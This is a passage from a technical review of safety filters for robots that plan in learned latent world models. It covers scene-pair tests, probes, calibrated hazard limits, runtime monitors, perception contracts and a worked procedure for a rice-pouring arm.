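A high overlap shows that a latent mixes safe and hazardous actions, but not what information it has lost. To test whether it had lost information about the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes. In each pair, the ball has the same position and velocity and receives the same pushes, but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that ignores the block classifies the action the same way in both scenes, so it is wrong in one of them.

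With the planner latent, both scenes fell into the same cell in every pair. This happened in 98% of pairs with the jointly trained latent and in 9% with the safety latent. The filter on the planner latent treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

The images show the block, so the encoder had dropped it. The world model's training probably did little to make the encoder keep it. The encoder learned to predict the next latent and, as Toso and colleagues propose, to recover the robot's actions. Learning to recover actions favours things that those actions change, and the block stays where it is.

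Scene pairs don't require a record of the full state. A team can make them with a real robot by photographing a table, moving one object and photographing the table again, but someone must first suspect that the object matters.

### Probes and interventions

A probe that recovers one quantity from the latent, such as the block's position, gives more detail than a scene pair, but training it requires the true value of that quantity for every example. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a probe for each physical variable and compares its error with that of a control model trained on randomly shuffled answers. A score of 100% means the probe does no better than the control. Without this baseline, a small error may only mean that the variable hardly changes.

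The result also depends on the kind of probe. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares a new world model with an older one on a task in which a robot pushes a block. A linear probe recovered the block's angle more accurately from the older model, but a small nonlinear probe recovered the physical state more accurately from the new model's latent. The amount of training data matters too. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a probe on the older model reached an R² of 0.27 with 1% of its training data and 0.74 with all of it. A poor score from a small probe is therefore weak evidence that the representation lacks the information.

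A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe recovers, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) explains. To test whether it does, researchers change the part of the latent that seems to encode the block's position and check whether the model's output changes as it should. The edit must leave everything else alone, since a filter might also refuse an action because the edited latent matches no real scene. Scene pairs avoid this problem because researchers change the scene itself and let the encoder produce the latent, but the pairs can't show which part of the latent encodes the block.

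### A 2% limit and a hazard accepted 15% of the time

Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to accept 2% of hazards. They then tested the three filters on new episodes:

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
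| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error, but the ones on the planner latent and the jointly trained latent accepted many more of the hazards that existed only because of the block than the third did. The overall rate does not reveal this difference in safety.

Both results can be true because most hazards in the maze involve a wall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hazards are wall hazards and 100 are block hazards. A filter that accepts 3 wall hazards and 15 block hazards accepts 18 of the 1,000, or 1.8%. Calibration limits only this overall rate. If one kind of hazard made up 1% of all hazards, the filter could accept it every time and still meet a 2% limit.

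The limit holds for any score, but a poor score leads to more refusals because the threshold has to be stricter to meet the limit. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets such a limit for a vision-language model that evaluates a camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it.

Calibrating on each kind of hazard separately can reveal that a filter doesn't detect one of them, but it doesn't fix the filter. The team needs a different latent, because the filter on the planner latent gives both scenes of a pair almost the same score. A threshold that refused 98% of the dangerous scenes would also refuse about 98% of their safe twins.

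Refusals alone are a poor guide to what information a latent contains. When the researchers gave the same classifier the true positions of the ball and block, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the safety latent, even though the true state contains all the relevant information. The safety encoder had apparently arranged the information in a form that a small classifier could use more easily.

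Label errors matter more in calibration, where they change what the limit means, than in training, where they can make a filter refuse more. The team trained all its encoders and classifiers on an early version of the labels, which omitted contacts during the pushes. It then calibrated and tested them on corrected labels, and the filters still met the target.

Next, the researchers ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and the figures for goals and stopped runs refer to those:

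| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, while contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. But the safety latent also allowed more wall contacts than the other latents, about nine compared with one or two, perhaps partly because its filter let the ball keep moving. A team with an expensive or fragile robot might prefer the filter that stops too often.

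These results show that two filters with the same calibrated error rate can differ in safety. They don't establish that a separate encoder is always best, because they come from one maze and one world model, and the researchers trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each.

### From random pushes to a planner's choices

The 2% limit applies to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner proposes different actions. In the maze, it repeated the same push for all five steps, whereas random pushes can partly cancel each other. It also aimed for the goal, which took the ball to places random pushes rarely reach. Mootz and colleagues leave extending their limit to a planner's actions for future work.

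Scarbro and Mangal guard against a change of policy by estimating error rates separately for each state. This isn't possible here because a learned latent has no list of states. The direct alternative is to collect new hazards while the planner and filter run together, and recalibrate on them.

The limit also applies to each action separately, so the risk accumulates over an episode, as it does for a shield. If the planner proposes 30 hazardous actions and errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 45%. A planner that keeps proposing the same blocked route could reach 30 proposals quickly.

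When a running filter blocks an action, the robot doesn't carry it out, so the team testing the filter can't see whether the action was a hazard. In a simulator, the team can copy the scene and run the blocked action in the copy. With a real robot, the team has to run blocked actions somewhere that failures do no damage, such as over an empty tray.

The filter's own classifier should not decide when a test ends or whether it succeeded. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues ended a trial when the arm had lifted the pan or when the learned classifier marked a failure, so a false alarm could have ended a trial before the arm could lift the pan. Using a separate thermometer to detect failures would have avoided this.

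### Specifications that people can read

An engineer cannot interpret a latent of 192 numbers by inspecting it, so several groups write the specification in terms that people understand and connect those terms to the network.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to predict named quantities, such as the clearance in front of a car. Rules are formulas over the recent values of these quantities, for example "the front, left and right have all been clear for the last four steps". Each quantity is positive when its condition holds. In a formula, "and" takes the lowest of the values it joins, and "or" takes the highest.

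Suppose the predicted spare clearances are 2.6 m, 2.1 m and 2.4 m, and calibration shows that predictions are rarely more than 1.6 m too high. Subtracting 1.6 m from each leaves a lowest value of 0.5 m, so the monitor certifies the rule. The same calibration covers every formula that takes the lowest or highest of these values, because if each true value is at least as high as its lowered estimate, the lowest true value is at least as high as the lowest estimate, and likewise for the highest.

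The researchers tested this on 567 recorded driving scenes from Waymo, in which the lane-change rule above almost always held. The better monitor certified the rule in 77% of moments when the 90% guarantee applied to one randomly chosen moment, but in only 33% when it had to cover every moment of a scene at once. The monitor's images were simple overhead drawings made from the recorded data, so the test left out most of the difficulty of seeing through a camera. There is also still no formula for a hazard such as a spill of sweets.

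*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses reference images to specify hazards that have no formula. A condition holds when the current image's latent is close enough to that of a reference image. A user can combine these conditions over time with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for example to require that the gripper hold an object until it is over a box. AnySafe, described earlier, also defines a failure by an example but has no rules about order.

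In a simple driving simulation, conformal thresholds raised the share of true events that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor agreed with the correct labels 94% of the time and identified the order of events in four of five episodes. In the fifth, different stages of the task had similar latents. The user can look at the reference image but can't see why the encoder places another image near it.

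Another approach translates the latent representation into words. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, build a map from an image classifier's internal numbers to those of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Engineers can then write rules about concepts and check them formally. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) gives the example of checking whether a network that labels an image "truck" also detected "metallic" and "rectangular". If the concepts are wrong, the fault is in the encoder, and if the concepts are right but the label is wrong, the fault is in the later layers. These checks depend on how accurate the map is and how well CLIP represents the concepts. If the map is faulty, a proof that uses it does not establish that the classifier follows the rule.

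### Perception contracts and control with a proof

A perception contract specifies how wrong a network's output may be in each true state. For a car that follows another, it might allow an estimate between 36 m and 44 m when the true gap is 40 m. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions:

- Correctness: the controller keeps the car safe for every estimate that the contract allows.
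- Conformance: the network's real estimates always stay within the contract, in all the weather and lighting that it covers.

If correctness and conformance both hold and the car starts in a safe state, it stays safe, because each step ends in a state where the same argument applies. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary control theory, but they can only test conformance on data because nobody has a formula for how fog changes a camera image.

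The true gap is unknown on the road, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract. Given an estimate of 40 m, they compute every true gap that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. This set resembles a fiber, widened to allow for weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 simulated drives where the original system became unsafe, and lengthened the journey by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 to conformance failures, in which the true state was outside the set they had learned from data.

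In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues measure how far a proof about one environment can be trusted in another. They put intervals around the perception error rates, as Scarbro and Mangal do, and compute the lowest probability of safety for any error rates within those intervals. They then collect labelled data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates also lie within the intervals.

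The detector that missed 10 pedestrians in 100 test images had a miss-rate interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. Suppose it misses 12 out of 60 in fog. If every miss rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 27% probability that the rate in fog lies within that interval. The safety proof for clear weather is still correct, but the team should have only 27% confidence that it applies in fog. A wider interval would raise this confidence but lower the level of safety that the team can prove.

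*Pixels to Proofs* comes closest to a proof for control in a learned latent. Nath and colleagues plan as follows:

1. They measure how far the world model's predictions miss on held-out data and calibrate a region of possible error around each predicted latent.
2. They carry these regions forward along the plan, which gives a tube that should contain the real latents.
3. They accept the plan only if the failure classifier rates the whole tube as safe, and only if the tube stays among latents like those in the calibration data.

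Allowing an error probability of at most δ/T at each step keeps a plan's total error probability over T steps to at most δ. For a total of 10% over 20 steps, the limit is 0.5% per step, which requires at least 199 held-out transitions.

In simulation, two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle from 35 random starts. The method had no collisions, though the true collision rate could still be as high as 8%, and it reached the goal in 89% of runs. Without the tubes, the same planner was safe in 69% to 78% of runs, and a latent safety filter like Nakamura and colleagues' was safe in 37%. In another task, a gripper had to stay below 9 cm. The method succeeded in 94% of runs, and the latent filter failed in every run. On real arms, the researchers tested the planner without the safety constraints.

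The theorem covers the latents, and the classifier determines how they relate to the obstacle. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier on rendered images so that it passes few violations among images of that kind. But a planner searches for plans that the classifier passes, so it may settle on the latents that the classifier misjudges. If the encoder has dropped the obstacle, even a perfectly accurate tube can be useless for avoiding it.

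*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) avoids sampling by calculating every image that a given set of shifts and rotations could produce, then bounding where the controller could take the robot. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas over named quantities | With a chosen probability, no formula's true value is below the certified one | New episodes resemble the calibration episodes, for which the true quantities are known |
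| Reference images | With a chosen probability, the monitor detects a concept whenever it appears in a new demonstration | New demonstrations resemble the calibration ones |
| Concept maps | The network obeys a rule about concepts, as translated by the map | The map and the vision-language model are accurate |
| Perception contracts | The system stays safe in all the conditions covered | The network's errors never exceed the contract |
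| Intervals checked in a new place | A stated confidence that a stated safety probability still applies | Known controller and dynamics, and true states for the data from both places |
| Tubes in the latent | With a chosen probability, the latents stay in the tube for T steps | Prediction errors under the planner resemble those in calibration |
| Geometric bounds | The robot's future states stay within the bounds for every listed change to the scene | An accurate model of how each state looks to the camera |

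### A procedure for a robot that pours rice

No published method covers all four checks, but a team could combine them. For the arm that pours rice from an opaque bottle, the team might decide to let through at most 2% of the pours that would cause a spill.

| Step | What the team does | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defines the harm, such as more than 1 g of rice outside the bowl | Judgement |
| 2 | Has two people label the same images, and compares their labels with a scale under the tray | Established measurement; how much disagreement to accept is a judgement |
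| 3 | Lists the kinds of spill, such as a full bottle tilted too far or a bottle that slips in the gripper | Judgement; no test can prove the list complete |
| 4 | Records pairs that differ in one thing, such as a full and an empty bottle making the same movement | Established for the differences tested |
| 5 | Compares the overlap of several encoders and sensors | Proved for the logged data; the size of the cells is a judgement |
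| 6 | Calibrates the filter on at least 49 held-out spills of each kind | Established if new spills resemble them |
| 7 | Runs the planner over a tray, carries out refused pours too, and counts the spills that the filter would have accepted | Established for that planner and those conditions |
| 8 | Keeps a scale under the work surface in normal use and decides what result should stop the robot | Established measurement; the stopping rule is a judgement |

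A team with only a colour camera would not get past step 4. The full and empty bottles look identical until rice comes out, so every encoder fails on these pairs, and the team would have to add a touch sensor or have the arm weigh the bottle first. If the team skipped straight to step 6, calibration would succeed, but the robot would meet its error limit by refusing most pours, as the colour-only robot did.

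Step 7 takes the most work. To be 95% confident that the filter accepts fewer than 2% of spills of one kind, the team needs to test it on 149 independent pours that would cause such a spill, and the filter must reject all of them. Testing three kinds of spill takes 447 pours. The pours must vary in the ways that real ones will, because 149 tilts of one bottle in the same light are closer to one independent example than to 149.

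The team also has to decide which changes require new tests. A new planner proposes different pours, so steps 6 and 7 need new data. A new encoder changes every latent, so the team has to repeat steps 4 to 7. If the robot starts pouring boiling water, the team has to go back to step 1, because spilling 1 g of boiling water on somebody's hand is a different harm from spilling 1 g of rice on the table.
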